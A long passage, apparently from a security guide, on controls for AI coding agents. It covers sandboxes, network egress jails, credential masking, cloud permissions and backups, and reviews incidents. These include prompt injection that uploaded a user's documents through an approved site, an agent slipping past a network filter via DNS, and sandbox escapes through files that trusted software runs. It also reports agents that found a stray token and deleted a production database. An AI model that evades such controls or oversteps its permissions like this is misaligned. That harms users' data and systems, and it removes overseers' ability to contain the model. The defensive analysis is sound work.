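In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that sits between an agent and its tools. Microsoft says the toolkit applies fixed rules to each call instead of relying on guardrails that a model might interpret inconsistently. This design meets the requirement that a control sit outside the model, but whether the toolkit enforces anything depends on its configuration.

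Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four configurations that can leave an agent without effective rules. Periculo, an outside group, found them by attacking the toolkit. The table gives the list as of May 2026 and the question each configuration fails.

| Configuration | What happens | Microsoft's remedy | Question it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policies loaded | The engine allows every action | Load the policy files and use strict mode, which denies by default | Does it refuse when it breaks? |
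| Permissive mode in production | The engine allows every action by default | Keep this mode for development and testing | Does it refuse when it breaks? |
| Tool registered under an unexpected name | Rules written for the usual name don't apply | Use strict mode, and write rules as patterns instead of exact names | Does every path pass through it? |
| Toolkit imported but not configured | The agent appears governed, but no rules are in force | Run the toolkit's diagnostic commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit` | Does it refuse when it breaks? |

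Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a policy engine that refuses an action when evaluating a policy causes an error. If the policy is missing, no error occurs, so the engine allows every action, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". A team that tested only for crashes would miss this case and conclude that the engine fails safely.

The agent may also be able to change the toolkit itself. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application software, distinct from operating-system isolation. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted by the security vendor Runtime Guard, the policy engine and the agents run in the same process. Hostile code in that process could therefore alter the engine. A shell command runs in its own process, but with the engineer's permissions it might be able to edit the policy files. Microsoft recommends adding containers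 and network restrictions beneath the toolkit.

Strict mode amounts to an allow-list of tools. It can support the claim that the agent cannot call an unlisted tool, provided the agent can't add or rename tools. The claim doesn't cover what the listed tools can do. If an engineer leaves a general web tool off the list, or limits it to a few sites, but includes a shell, the agent can still fetch any page with `curl`. An allow-list blocks an outcome only if no listed tool or combination of listed tools can produce it.

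In Microsoft's example of a harmful combination, a policy permits an agent to read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent reads the customer list and posts it in a public channel. The engine checks both calls, and both comply with the policy.

Some harms, such as the example agent's back door, differ from legitimate work only in their purpose. As *Kairos* points out, nobody can specify a user's intent fully in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse will either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The back door therefore stays in the reduced class even if the monitor passes all four questions.

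### If all software has bugs

A sceptic could object that every control has some chance of failing. Sandboxes have flaws, administrators misconfigure them, and kernels need patches every month. On this view, an enforcing control differs from a reducing one only in having a lower failure rate.

A filter that catches 99% of planted instructions reduces risk, but repeated attempts can still get past it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. An attacker who can post many comments or web pages only has to keep rewording the instructions until one gets through.

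Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the sandbox's assumptions is false on this laptop, perhaps because the package is missing or the kernel has an exploitable flaw. If the assumptions hold, the 500th attempt fails just as the first did. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore at most 1%, however many are made. The filter's 1%, by contrast, applies to each attempt.

These numbers are illustrations, and the difference is less clear in practice. Attempts against a filter aren't fully independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch close copies. Repeated attempts can also defeat a check with no bugs. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which a computer making a million guesses a second would exhaust in under half a second. A claim that relies on a password therefore needs an assumption about the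 password's length or a limit on guesses.

The objection is strongest when the attacker, or the agent itself, can search for flaws. Karliner's article discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped containment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face. A capable agent with enough time may find the false assumption, so a 1% estimate made at the start of the year may be too low by the end of it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in 1975, when they wrote that if a systematic attack on a mechanism is logically impossible, the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

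Both kinds of control can fail, but for different reasons. A control that reduces risk, such as a filter, can miss an attack even when it works as intended. A control that enforces fails only when something specific is wrong, such as a missing package, an overlooked path or a bug, and someone can usually find and fix it. Fixing a kernel bug closes that route on every machine that installs the patch, whereas retraining a model against one wording of an attack may leave other wordings effective.

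The two kinds of control also need different evidence. A team can assess a filter by attacking it repeatedly and measuring how often it fails, but failed attacks on a sandbox are less informative. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", the specialists who tried to break into military computers. If they found no way in, the security of the system was still unknown. A team assessing an enforced control also has to check each path and each assumption in the claim.

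## Workstation access: what sandboxes, network limits and secret handling enforce

A coding agent's commands start with all of the engineer's permissions, so enforced controls on a laptop work by removing access to folders, network routes or passwords, or the ability to see other programs. The operating system is the best place to enforce these limits because they then also cover any programs that a command starts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, describes controls in the harness as insufficient for that reason.

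Coding agents differ in how much of this protection they provide. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026. It rates Codex's sandbox as the most serious effort, lists Claude Code's as optional, and finds that OpenCode has no sandbox, only permission rules. The table below compares Codex and Claude Code, using Anthropic's sandbox documentation and two OpenAI guides, *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*.

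| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on; unavailable on native Windows | On in the default mode |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Writing files | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | No site until someone or something approves it | Off |
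| If the sandbox can't apply the rules | By default, runs commands without it when it can't start | Refuses the command |
| Outside the sandbox | File tools, web fetch, hooks, local tool servers | App connectors, tool servers, browser control |

### Limits on files

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the disk, with some folders writable, some read-only and some missing. The kernel enforces this view, so the agent can't get around it by rewording the command.

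Write limits stop the agent from deleting or altering anything outside the project. NVIDIA points out that a laptop runs some files automatically, such as the script that sets up each new terminal window, so an agent that can edit one of these can run code later with no sandbox. Write limits prevent this too, but they don't protect the project folder itself, because the agent has to be able to change and delete files there.

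Read limits need more work from the user, because neither product hides credentials by default. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the user must name each file or folder to block. Codex's newer permission profiles can block files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`. On Linux and Windows, Codex finds the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to set how many folders deep it looks. With a depth of three, a `.env` file five folders down would stay readable.

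Some files can't be hidden from the agent without breaking its work. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines an agent that has to compile a research program without reading part of the source code. The compiler runs under the agent's user account and starts from the agent's shell, so its reads differ from the agent's only in their purpose and in where the contents go. An agent that can edit the build instructions can also make the build print the protected file. The paper's negative results apply to users without administrator rights on the host machine, since an administrator could install a stricter rule in the kernel. This means the example agent can probably read any password that the test suite reads from a file.

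### Why configuration files need their own rule

NVIDIA's red team divides its controls into three that it considers mandatory and six that it recommends.

| Control | Status | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good sites | Mandatory | Stops data leaving and stops an attacker from opening a remote shell |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Prevents several kinds of sandbox escape and lasting footholds |
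| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | These files can start programs that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Hooks and start-up scripts otherwise run unrestricted |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel exposes the whole machine |
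| Ask for approval every time an action breaks the isolation rules | Recommended | One legitimate approval can let a later attack through |
| Supply secrets per task | Recommended | An attacker gets only what the current task needs |
| Rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old sandboxes accumulate secrets and code |

The rule on configuration files is the strictest. NVIDIA would let the user approve exceptions for most writes outside the workspace, but none for the agent's own configuration files. The harness shouldn't offer the choice, and a person has to make any changes to those files by hand.

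Configuration files need this treatment because many of them contain commands. A hook, for example, is a command that the harness runs automatically on an event such as the user submitting a prompt. The entry for a local tool server includes the command that starts it. Harnesses often run both kinds of command outside the sandbox, so an agent that can write to these files can get a command run with the engineer's full permissions. Other configuration files list allowed and forbidden commands, or contain instructions that steer later sessions.

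Many of these files are in the project folder, where an ordinary write limit still lets the agent change them. They are also shared through the repository. NVIDIA warns that if an agent commits a malicious hook, it can affect everyone who clones the project.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings, hooks, skills and tool-server list, and to the parts of the `.git` folder that can run commands. Users can't exempt any of these files individually. Codex makes its own configuration folder and the whole `.git` folder read-only, so sandboxed commands can't commit code. Neither list includes the project's main instruction file, `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, although NVIDIA advises protecting such files. To stop planted instructions from carrying over into later sessions, an engineer has to add that file to the blocked paths and also block the file-editing tool from changing it.

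A rule that blocks writes doesn't protect against hostile configuration that was already in the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, opening someone else's repository to review it would trigger a hook that the attacker had committed. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs project configuration. NVIDIA lists hostile hooks already present in a repository among the vulnerabilities that its mandatory controls leave open.

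NVIDIA designed this ranking around prompt injection and explicitly leaves users to deal with inaccurate output from the tools. A control that ranks low may therefore still be the main defence against an accident.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An agent with limited file access can still interfere with other running programs. Linux namespaces prevent this by giving a group of processes its own view of part of the system, such as the running programs or the network. claude-sandbox uses a namespace to stop the agent from shutting down the engineer's other programs or inspecting their memory. It also removes the privileges that would let a program change system settings.

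According to claude-sandbox's *Sandbox internals*, the agent can still list the other programs and read the commands that started them. A kernel setting that is on by default in Ubuntu and Debian keeps those programs' memory and environment variables private. The agent could therefore see a password that the engineer types as part of a command, but not one in an environment variable.

Containers combine several namespaces and can enclose the whole harness. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, but Anthropic notes that running the harness in a container also restricts the file tools, hooks and tool servers.

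Namespaces and containers rely on the laptop's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code escape. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two stronger options. gVisor, a software layer between the container and the kernel, handles most of a program's requests itself. An attacker would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel, and breaking that kernel doesn't directly affect the laptop.

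A virtual machine's isolation depends on the security of the hypervisor (the software that runs it) and of the code that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. Both options also slow work down. Anthropic reports that gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation, but that work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. That is a serious drawback for a coding agent that installs packages and runs tests all day. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory.

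None of these barriers protects what the user deliberately shares across it. If the engineer gives a virtual machine access to the whole home folder, the agent can read the SSH keys there without attacking any kernel. Isolation can also interfere with other security tools. When Anthropic put Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine, corporate security teams found that their monitoring software could no longer detect the agent's activity. Administrators can now retrieve the event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

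### Blocking internal addresses

Office networks often contain machines with weak passwords or none, because their owners assume that outsiders can't reach them. An agent on a laptop is already inside. claude-sandbox deals with this by giving Claude a restricted network connection, which it calls an egress jail. claude-sandbox's *Jail Claude’s egress in a per-process netns with a routing allowlist* (2026) explains how the launcher sets it up:

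1. It creates a network namespace, which begins with no connection to anything.
2. A helper program called pasta, running outside the namespace, connects it to the internet.
3. The launcher adds routes that discard all traffic to the address ranges reserved for private networks, to the local subnet, and to the range that includes the address where cloud servers collect their credentials. It then reopens only the gateway, the name servers and any devices the user has listed.
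4. Claude starts, inside bubblewrap.

The order matters, because if Claude started before the launcher had locked the routes, it would have a moment of open access.

This design does well on the four questions. The kernel applies the routes without involving a model. They cover every program Claude starts, whatever protocol it uses. The project rejected the simpler option of setting a proxy address in an environment variable, because a hostile program could ignore the variable and connect directly. The routes belong to a parent namespace that Claude has no authority over, and when the developers tried to delete one from inside the jail, the kernel blocked the attempt. The list of permitted devices is in a system folder that Claude can't edit. If pasta or another required component is missing, Claude won't launch.

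The protection still depends on bubblewrap, since a program that escaped it could reconfigure the network. A user can also turn the jail off with one setting. claude-sandbox's *Locked-down defences* pairs almost every defence with an automated check that it is working, but the jail has no such check yet. The developers tested the jail by hand when they adopted it, which is weak evidence that it works on a different laptop six months later.

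The jail doesn't stop data from leaving for the public internet. Its routes only check the destination address against a list of private ranges, so the jail allows traffic to any server with a public address, whether it is the project's package registry or an attacker's server. claude-sandbox describes the jail as a defence against an agent moving laterally into internal machines, and recommends adding Claude Code's domain filter to limit which public sites the agent can contact.

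### Limiting which sites the agent can contact

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the network. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards its requests. The proxy filters by name instead of address, comparing each requested site with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in an ordinary session the user gets a prompt the first time a command needs a new site. The `strictAllowlist` setting refuses unlisted sites without asking, which removes the risk that a tired engineer approves one.

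Most database programs don't use the filter's proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an allowed host. This would stop the example agent from deleting the production database through an ordinary database connection, but also from working on the staging database. The usual workaround is to exempt a command from the sandbox, and that command then runs with all of the engineer's access. If the command is a script in the project folder, the agent can edit it before it runs.

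Codex turns network access off by default. If a user turns it on without also enabling Codex's network proxy, commands have unrestricted access. With the proxy enabled, Codex blocks all external sites except those the user allows. It also blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI calls this check a best effort because a hostile DNS server could change its answer afterward.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it also relies on the site name supplied by the program it is restricting. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one. The proxy's filter doesn't apply to Claude's built-in web fetch tool, which follows separate permission rules. Traffic can also bypass a filter through other protocols. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes how a research agent at OpenAI got past a network filter using DNS, the system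 that looks up site names. NVIDIA advises restricting DNS lookups to trusted servers.

Even a flawless network filter lets an agent use any function of an approved site. An outside researcher showed this with Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's servers. Claude followed hidden instructions in a file and uploaded the user's documents to those servers, using a key that belonged to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of approved sites. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. It now treats each entry on the list as granting access to every function the site offers. The fix was to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

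Few companies can do the same for sites they don't run. If the example agent is allowed to contact the host of its code repository, it may also be able to post a public comment there. The proxy therefore only prevents the agent from connecting through it to unlisted sites. This is still useful because it blocks an attacker's own server. When NVIDIA's red team attacked agents behind strict network limits, it had to work through the agents, which was slower and less reliable than connecting to the machine directly.

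### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Network limits matter less if the agent can't read anything worth stealing. claude-sandbox replaces the home folder with an empty one and adds back only what Claude needs, which hides SSH keys and saved cloud logins without anyone having to list them. It also clears every environment variable except those on a short list. This puts most credentials on a typical laptop out of reach, apart from the repository tokens it deliberately leaves visible.

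How well this works depends on where other programs keep their secrets. claude-sandbox shows the agent only two folders inside `~/.config`, where command-line tools are supposed to store credentials, so a newly installed tool's credentials are hidden by default. It shows nearly all of `~/.local/share` and `~/.cache`, because builds need the plug-ins and downloads stored there. If a badly designed tool stores a password in either folder, the agent can read it. The project folder is fully visible, so the agent can also read any production passwords in a `.env` file there.

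Some credentials can't be removed because the agent has to use them. Injection lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. The agent sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside its environment adds it and forwards the request. Claude Code has a version of this called masking. A sandboxed command gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token on requests to approved sites. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting.

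Masking can fail safely or unsafely. Without decryption, the placeholder reaches the site unchanged and the login fails without exposing the secret. Users can also mask only part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning and leaves the real file readable, so Anthropic recommends changing that setting when the secret might be present. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely.

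Both companies separate the agent from its secrets more thoroughly in their cloud products. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential on its own servers and adds it to requests there. The proxy that adds it also blocks requests to delete branches, which limits what the agent can do with the credential.

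That second limit matters because injection alone prevents only theft of the token. An attacker who controls the example agent can't copy the token and use it later from another computer, but can still push a back door through the proxy.

NVIDIA ranks secret injection and read limits below its mandatory controls, but its later work supports ranking them higher. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that plaintext secrets were one of four recurring weaknesses in six months of red-team testing. Even where network limits prevented direct theft, the testers often got agents to reveal credentials in the chat window. For an agent that needs the open web, as the example agent does, hiding credentials is a stronger defence than limiting network access.

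### Files that trusted software acts on later

Pillar's researchers found sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In these escapes, trusted software outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors have released patches, while Google downgraded the two reports about its tools.

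Patches fix the affected programs, but the general problem is hard to avoid on a developer's laptop. Editors and their extensions constantly read the project folder, and some of its contents affect which programs they start. For this reason, OpenAI warns users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive. The engineer can cause the same problem by running the project's tests in an ordinary terminal after the agent has edited them. Any mistake or hostile code in those tests then runs with the engineer's full permissions.

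A claim about a sandbox therefore also needs the assumption that nothing outside the sandbox runs or loads the files the agent wrote. This is much more likely to hold if the editor and everything it starts run inside the sandbox, as NVIDIA recommends. *Tracekit Box* instead runs the agent in a small virtual machine and treats the return of finished work as an exit that the host must control, like the network. Having a person review the files at that exit is a reducing control.

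### The example agent's laptop failures

Suppose the engineer chooses a strict setup that still lets the agent do its job. The harness, the editor and the terminal for running tests run inside a virtual machine. The laptop shares one project folder with the virtual machine and makes the settings and instruction files in that folder read-only. Rules on the laptop block traffic from the virtual machine to internal addresses but leave the public web open, because the agent reads documentation on many sites. A proxy on the laptop adds the repository token and the staging credential to requests. The engineer has removed the production password from the project's configuration file.

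All the protected entries below assume that the hypervisor has no flaw the agent can exploit and that no program on the laptop itself runs files from the project folder. The numbers match those in the earlier list of 14 failures.

| No. | Failure | Class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider obtains the SSH key | Protected | The project folder contains no copy of the key |
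| 2 | An outsider obtains the repository token or a cloud credential | Protected | The proxy never returns a credential to the agent, and no other copy is in the project folder |
| 3 | Customer data leaves the company | Reduced | The agent can read staging data and contact any public site, so only the model's training and similar measures stand in the way |
| 6 | The agent deletes the production database with a password found on the laptop | Protected | No production credential remains in the project folder |
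| 8 | The agent destroys work on the laptop | Protected outside the project folder; reduced inside it | The laptop shares only that folder; recent copies elsewhere limit the loss inside it |
| 9 | A package escapes the sandbox through a kernel flaw | Protected | The flaw is in the virtual machine's own kernel |
| 10 | The agent interferes with an internal machine | Protected | The engineer has not listed that machine as an exception |
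| 11 | Planted instructions carry over into later sessions | Protected for settings and instruction files; reduced for other files | The agent may reread planted text in ordinary project files |
| 12 | The agent weakens its restrictions or alters its logs | Protected | The rules and logs are on the laptop, outside the virtual machine |

A control can change an entry's class without removing all of the risk, as in failure 9. The engineer relied on the kernel being patched promptly when it was shared. With a virtual machine, a kernel exploit gives an attacker control of a machine that holds little besides the project, and the laptop's safety depends on the hypervisor. The attacker could still use the repository token and the staging role through the proxy.

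The same agent in a standard installation of Claude Code, with the sandbox off, would have none of these protections, so every failure in the table would at best be reduced rather than prevented.

The risk of failure 3 is the hardest to reduce on the laptop. Limiting connections to a short list of approved sites would block unknown servers but leave the attack tree's other channels open. Removing customer records from staging would help more, provided no exports or logs containing them remain in the project folder.

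## Cloud access: what permissions, separate accounts and backups enforce

Even in the strict laptop setup, the example agent can use its staging role and repository token through the proxy. The cloud provider decides whether to carry out each request made with the role, so any limit on the agent's use of the role has to be set with the provider.

### How a cloud provider decides a request

Suppose the company uses Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each request to AWS carries a signature that identifies the sender as a user or role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. The request also specifies an action, such as deletion, and a resource, such as a database. AWS checks these details against the customer's policies, which list allowed and denied actions.

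Documentation from AWS (2025) explains the logic. For a role acting within one account, it works roughly like this:

1. AWS starts from refusal. Only the root user, the account's original owner login, has full access by default.
2. It searches every applicable policy for an explicit deny. A single match ends the process.
3. It checks the limits that the organisation has set for the whole account.
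4. It looks for a policy that allows the action, usually one attached to the role.
5. It checks the role's permission boundary, which is a ceiling on what the role's own policies can grant.
6. It checks the session policy, an extra limit that a program can request when it takes on the role.

In the usual case, the role can do only what every layer allows and no policy denies:

permitted actions = (organisation limits ∩ role policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy) − explicit denies

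The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in both lists. If the role policy allows reading, writing and deleting files but the session policy allows only reading, the session can only read.

Policies attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, are an exception. They can grant access directly to a particular session, even if the ceiling omits that permission. An explicit deny still blocks the access, so it is the safer choice for anything the agent must never do.

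AWS checks permissions outside the model and refuses any action that no policy allows. Planted text can change which request the agent sends, but the text isn't part of what AWS checks. The check covers every route to AWS, because a shell command, a script and a tool server all need the same permission.

Whether the agent can change its own permissions depends on how the customer configures its role. A role that can edit policies or create access keys can give itself more access. *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from the training company KodeKloud, recommends explicitly denying those actions first.

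### Giving the agent its own identity

In its 2026 guidance on agent access, AWS warns that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator logins. Those logins have broad permissions because the person using them was expected to exercise judgement. AWS advises assuming that an agent may use any permission it has, and asking how much harm that would cause.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own role, with fewer permissions than the engineer's. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* similarly recommends a dedicated credential for each tool server. A separate role also gives the agent its own entries in the cloud provider's logs and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

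Some companies prefer to keep one role and apply stricter rules when an agent uses it. AWS supports this for tool servers that it runs itself using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. AWS labels requests that come through those servers, so a policy can deny deletions to the agent but allow them to the engineer. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes deny policies with a similar purpose.

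This approach doesn't work for an agent with a shell. AWS warns that if the agent runs an ordinary AWS command, the request has no label, so the deny rule doesn't apply. Such rules can also go out of date. AWS has changed how its MCP server handles permissions, and says in its troubleshooting advice that deny rules written for the old permissions no longer have any effect. An administrator who hasn't retested a rule may wrongly believe it still blocks requests.

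### Short-lived credentials and permission ceilings

A session policy can narrow a role to a single task. In AWS's example, a program takes on a broad data role with a read-only session policy and receives credentials that last an hour. In KodeKloud's example, the credentials last 15 minutes and give read access to only one set of logs.

Something outside the agent has to request these credentials, because an agent that can assume the role itself can leave out the session policy. Teams that build their own agents can add this step to their code. AWS notes that users of ready-made tools such as Claude Code can't change how the tool requests credentials, so they need to choose a role with narrow permissions beforehand. In the example, the laptop's proxy could request the narrowed credential because it runs outside the virtual machine.

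Credential expiry mainly limits the harm from theft, because a thief who copies a 15-minute credential has little time to use it. An agent can still do a lot of damage in 15 minutes. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. The credential's scope therefore matters much more than its lifetime for limiting accidental damage.

A permission boundary limits what the agent's role can do, even if an administrator later attaches a broader policy by mistake. Organisation-wide limits do the same for every role in an account. A boundary works best on a role that only the agent uses, because a boundary on the engineer's own role would restrict the engineer too.

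### Separate accounts and read-only databases

Staging and production can share an account, with policies that keep them apart, but then a single badly written policy can connect them. AWS calls accounts a "hard boundary" and strongly recommends separate ones for production and testing. According to AWS, no access exists between accounts unless a customer explicitly allows it. With separate accounts, whether the staging role can delete production resources depends mainly on whether someone has opened a connection between the accounts, rather than on the wording of every staging policy.

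Separate accounts don't help if the agent finds a credential for the other account. The production database password is a particular problem because the database accepts it regardless of which cloud account the request came from. To close that path, the company has to remove the password from where the agent can find it, block database connections from the laptop and staging, or make the login read-only.

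If the agent has a read-only login, the database rejects its commands to change or delete records. The agent could still read every customer record and send it elsewhere. A read-only login also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the whole database server, because that action goes through the cloud provider.

### Deletion locks, spending limits and rate limits

A deletion lock makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone removes the lock. It is an enforced control only if the agent's role lacks permission to remove it. Otherwise the lock just adds a step, which may stop a hasty mistake but not an agent that persists in trying to delete the resource.

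The lock also has to cover whichever route the agent uses to delete resources. Terraform, a widely used program that builds cloud resources from configuration files, has a setting called `prevent_destroy` that makes it reject a plan that would delete a marked resource. The setting does not block a deletion request sent straight to the provider. KodeKloud warns that some ordinary-looking changes make Terraform delete a resource and build a new one, which for a database means losing the data.

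A budget alert reports money that the agent has already spent, so it only reduces the risk of a large bill. A quota on the number of servers stops the agent from starting more once it reaches the limit. If the role can run at most 20 servers at $1 an hour each, they can cost at most 20 × 24 × $1 = $480 a day. The quota caps the whole bill only if the role can't create other paid resources or request a higher quota.

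Rate limits help when the damage takes many requests, such as deleting a million files one at a time, but they don't stop a single request that deletes everything.

### Preventing a deletion and undoing one

Delayed deletion and backups limit how long the damage lasts and how much data the company loses, but they don't stop the agent from acting. The same control can therefore protect against "the company permanently loses last week's data" without preventing "the agent deletes the database".

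| Control | Does it prevent the deletion? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role without permission to delete | Yes | Deletion with another credential |
| Separate production account | Yes, for staging roles | Production credentials found elsewhere |
| Read-only database login | Yes, for records | Leaks, and deletion of the server through the cloud |
| Deletion lock | Yes, if the agent can't remove it | Changes that ruin the data without deleting the resource |
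| Delayed deletion | No | An interruption to service, and permanent loss if nobody notices in time |
| Backup the agent can't reach | No | An interruption, and anything newer than the last backup |

A backup is only useful if an agent that deletes the original data can't delete the backup too. AWS offers a vault lock whose compliance mode becomes permanent after a grace period. AWS then refuses to delete a backup before its retention period ends, even for the root user. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a separate vault for backup copies that has this lock from the start.

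The lock protects existing backups, but an agent that can switch off the backup schedule could stop new ones from being made, leaving the company with increasingly outdated copies. Backups don't help with leaked data, because restoring a database doesn't take the records back from whoever received them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database with one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it do so.

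The agent found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. The agent deleted one in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars that the businesses had no record of.

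Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. In Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. PocketOS evidently didn't know it could count on these copies, since Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion.

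Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single environment, and that the token used here had the broadest scope available, though he concedes that Railway's setup process made that hard to see. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment, so any token for changing production domains could also have deleted production volumes. A credential limited to particular operations, which Railway didn't offer, would have blocked this route, as would keeping the token off the developer's machine.

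The deletion was a reduced risk. PocketOS had rules against destructive actions in its project instructions, and Cursor advertised its own guardrails, but neither was an enforced control. Crane also published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed and broken its rules, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and the token would have allowed the deletion whatever the reason. The loss of the backups was an unprotected risk, because PocketOS had overlooked the possibility that one request could delete both the data and its backups.

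Before the PocketOS accident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested directly through its API took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed the difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to API deletions (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab's claim that the problem can't recur is true of immediate permanent loss, but an agent with the same token could still take a production database offline.

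Crane also complains that there was no confirmation step and no rate limit. A confirmation step would have helped if the agent couldn't complete it itself. A rate limit would not have stopped a single request, and a credential that expired after 15 minutes would have helped only if it had expired before the agent found it.

### Steve Yegge's production access

In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the programmer Steve Yegge, who had been giving his coding agents more and more freedom to see how productive they could become. When Yegge gave one access to his production systems on Google Cloud, it promptly erased a production database password and locked his network.

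Unlike PocketOS, which didn't realise what its token allowed, Yegge granted production access deliberately. He describes running agents with permission checks disabled as "dangerous and stupid". The missing control was a role that couldn't change passwords or network settings in production. Read-only production access would have prevented those changes and still let the agent investigate problems. His account mentions no control on what the agent could change, so the failure was unprotected by choice, or reduced if the model's general training counts as a control.

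### Allowed and wanted

A better policy can't prevent every accident of this kind, because a permission system, like a sandbox, doesn't check whether anyone wanted the result. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live site and a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish real resources from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from AWS support.

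Deleting duplicates was a legitimate task, but deleting an original takes the same kind of request. A policy can distinguish the two only if someone has already marked the original as protected or put it in another account. Otherwise, an agent with permission to delete duplicates can also delete things the company needs that are stored in the same place.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent shows how a vendor can combine both kinds of control. It works on GitHub's servers and proposes code changes as draft pull requests. GitHub lists its risks and the measures against them, which can be sorted as follows:

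| Measure | Class | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push to only one branch | Enforced | Covers the agent's own access, not other credentials placed in its environment |
| The agent can't approve or merge a pull request | Enforced | Same |
| The person who requested the work can't approve it | Enforced | The repository must require approvals |
| Automated workflows wait for a person to click a button | Enforced | An administrator can turn this off, and the person may approve harmful code |
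| The agent never receives comments from people without write access | Enforced | Hostile text can still arrive by other routes |
| GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments | Reducing | Visible text can also contain an attack |
| Scanners check the code for flaws and exposed secrets | Reducing | Scanners miss things |
| A person reviews the code before merging | Reducing | So do reviewers |

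Giving an agent its own identity can create a gap in code approval. Many companies require a second person to approve each change. If an agent submits code under its own name, the engineer who requested the code could approve it as the second person, leaving only one human involved. GitHub prevents this by treating the requester as a co-author who can't approve the work.

AWS's framework labels code scanners "deterministic" because they give the same result every time. That alone doesn't make them enforced controls against bad code, because a scanner with no rule for a particular back door will always miss it.

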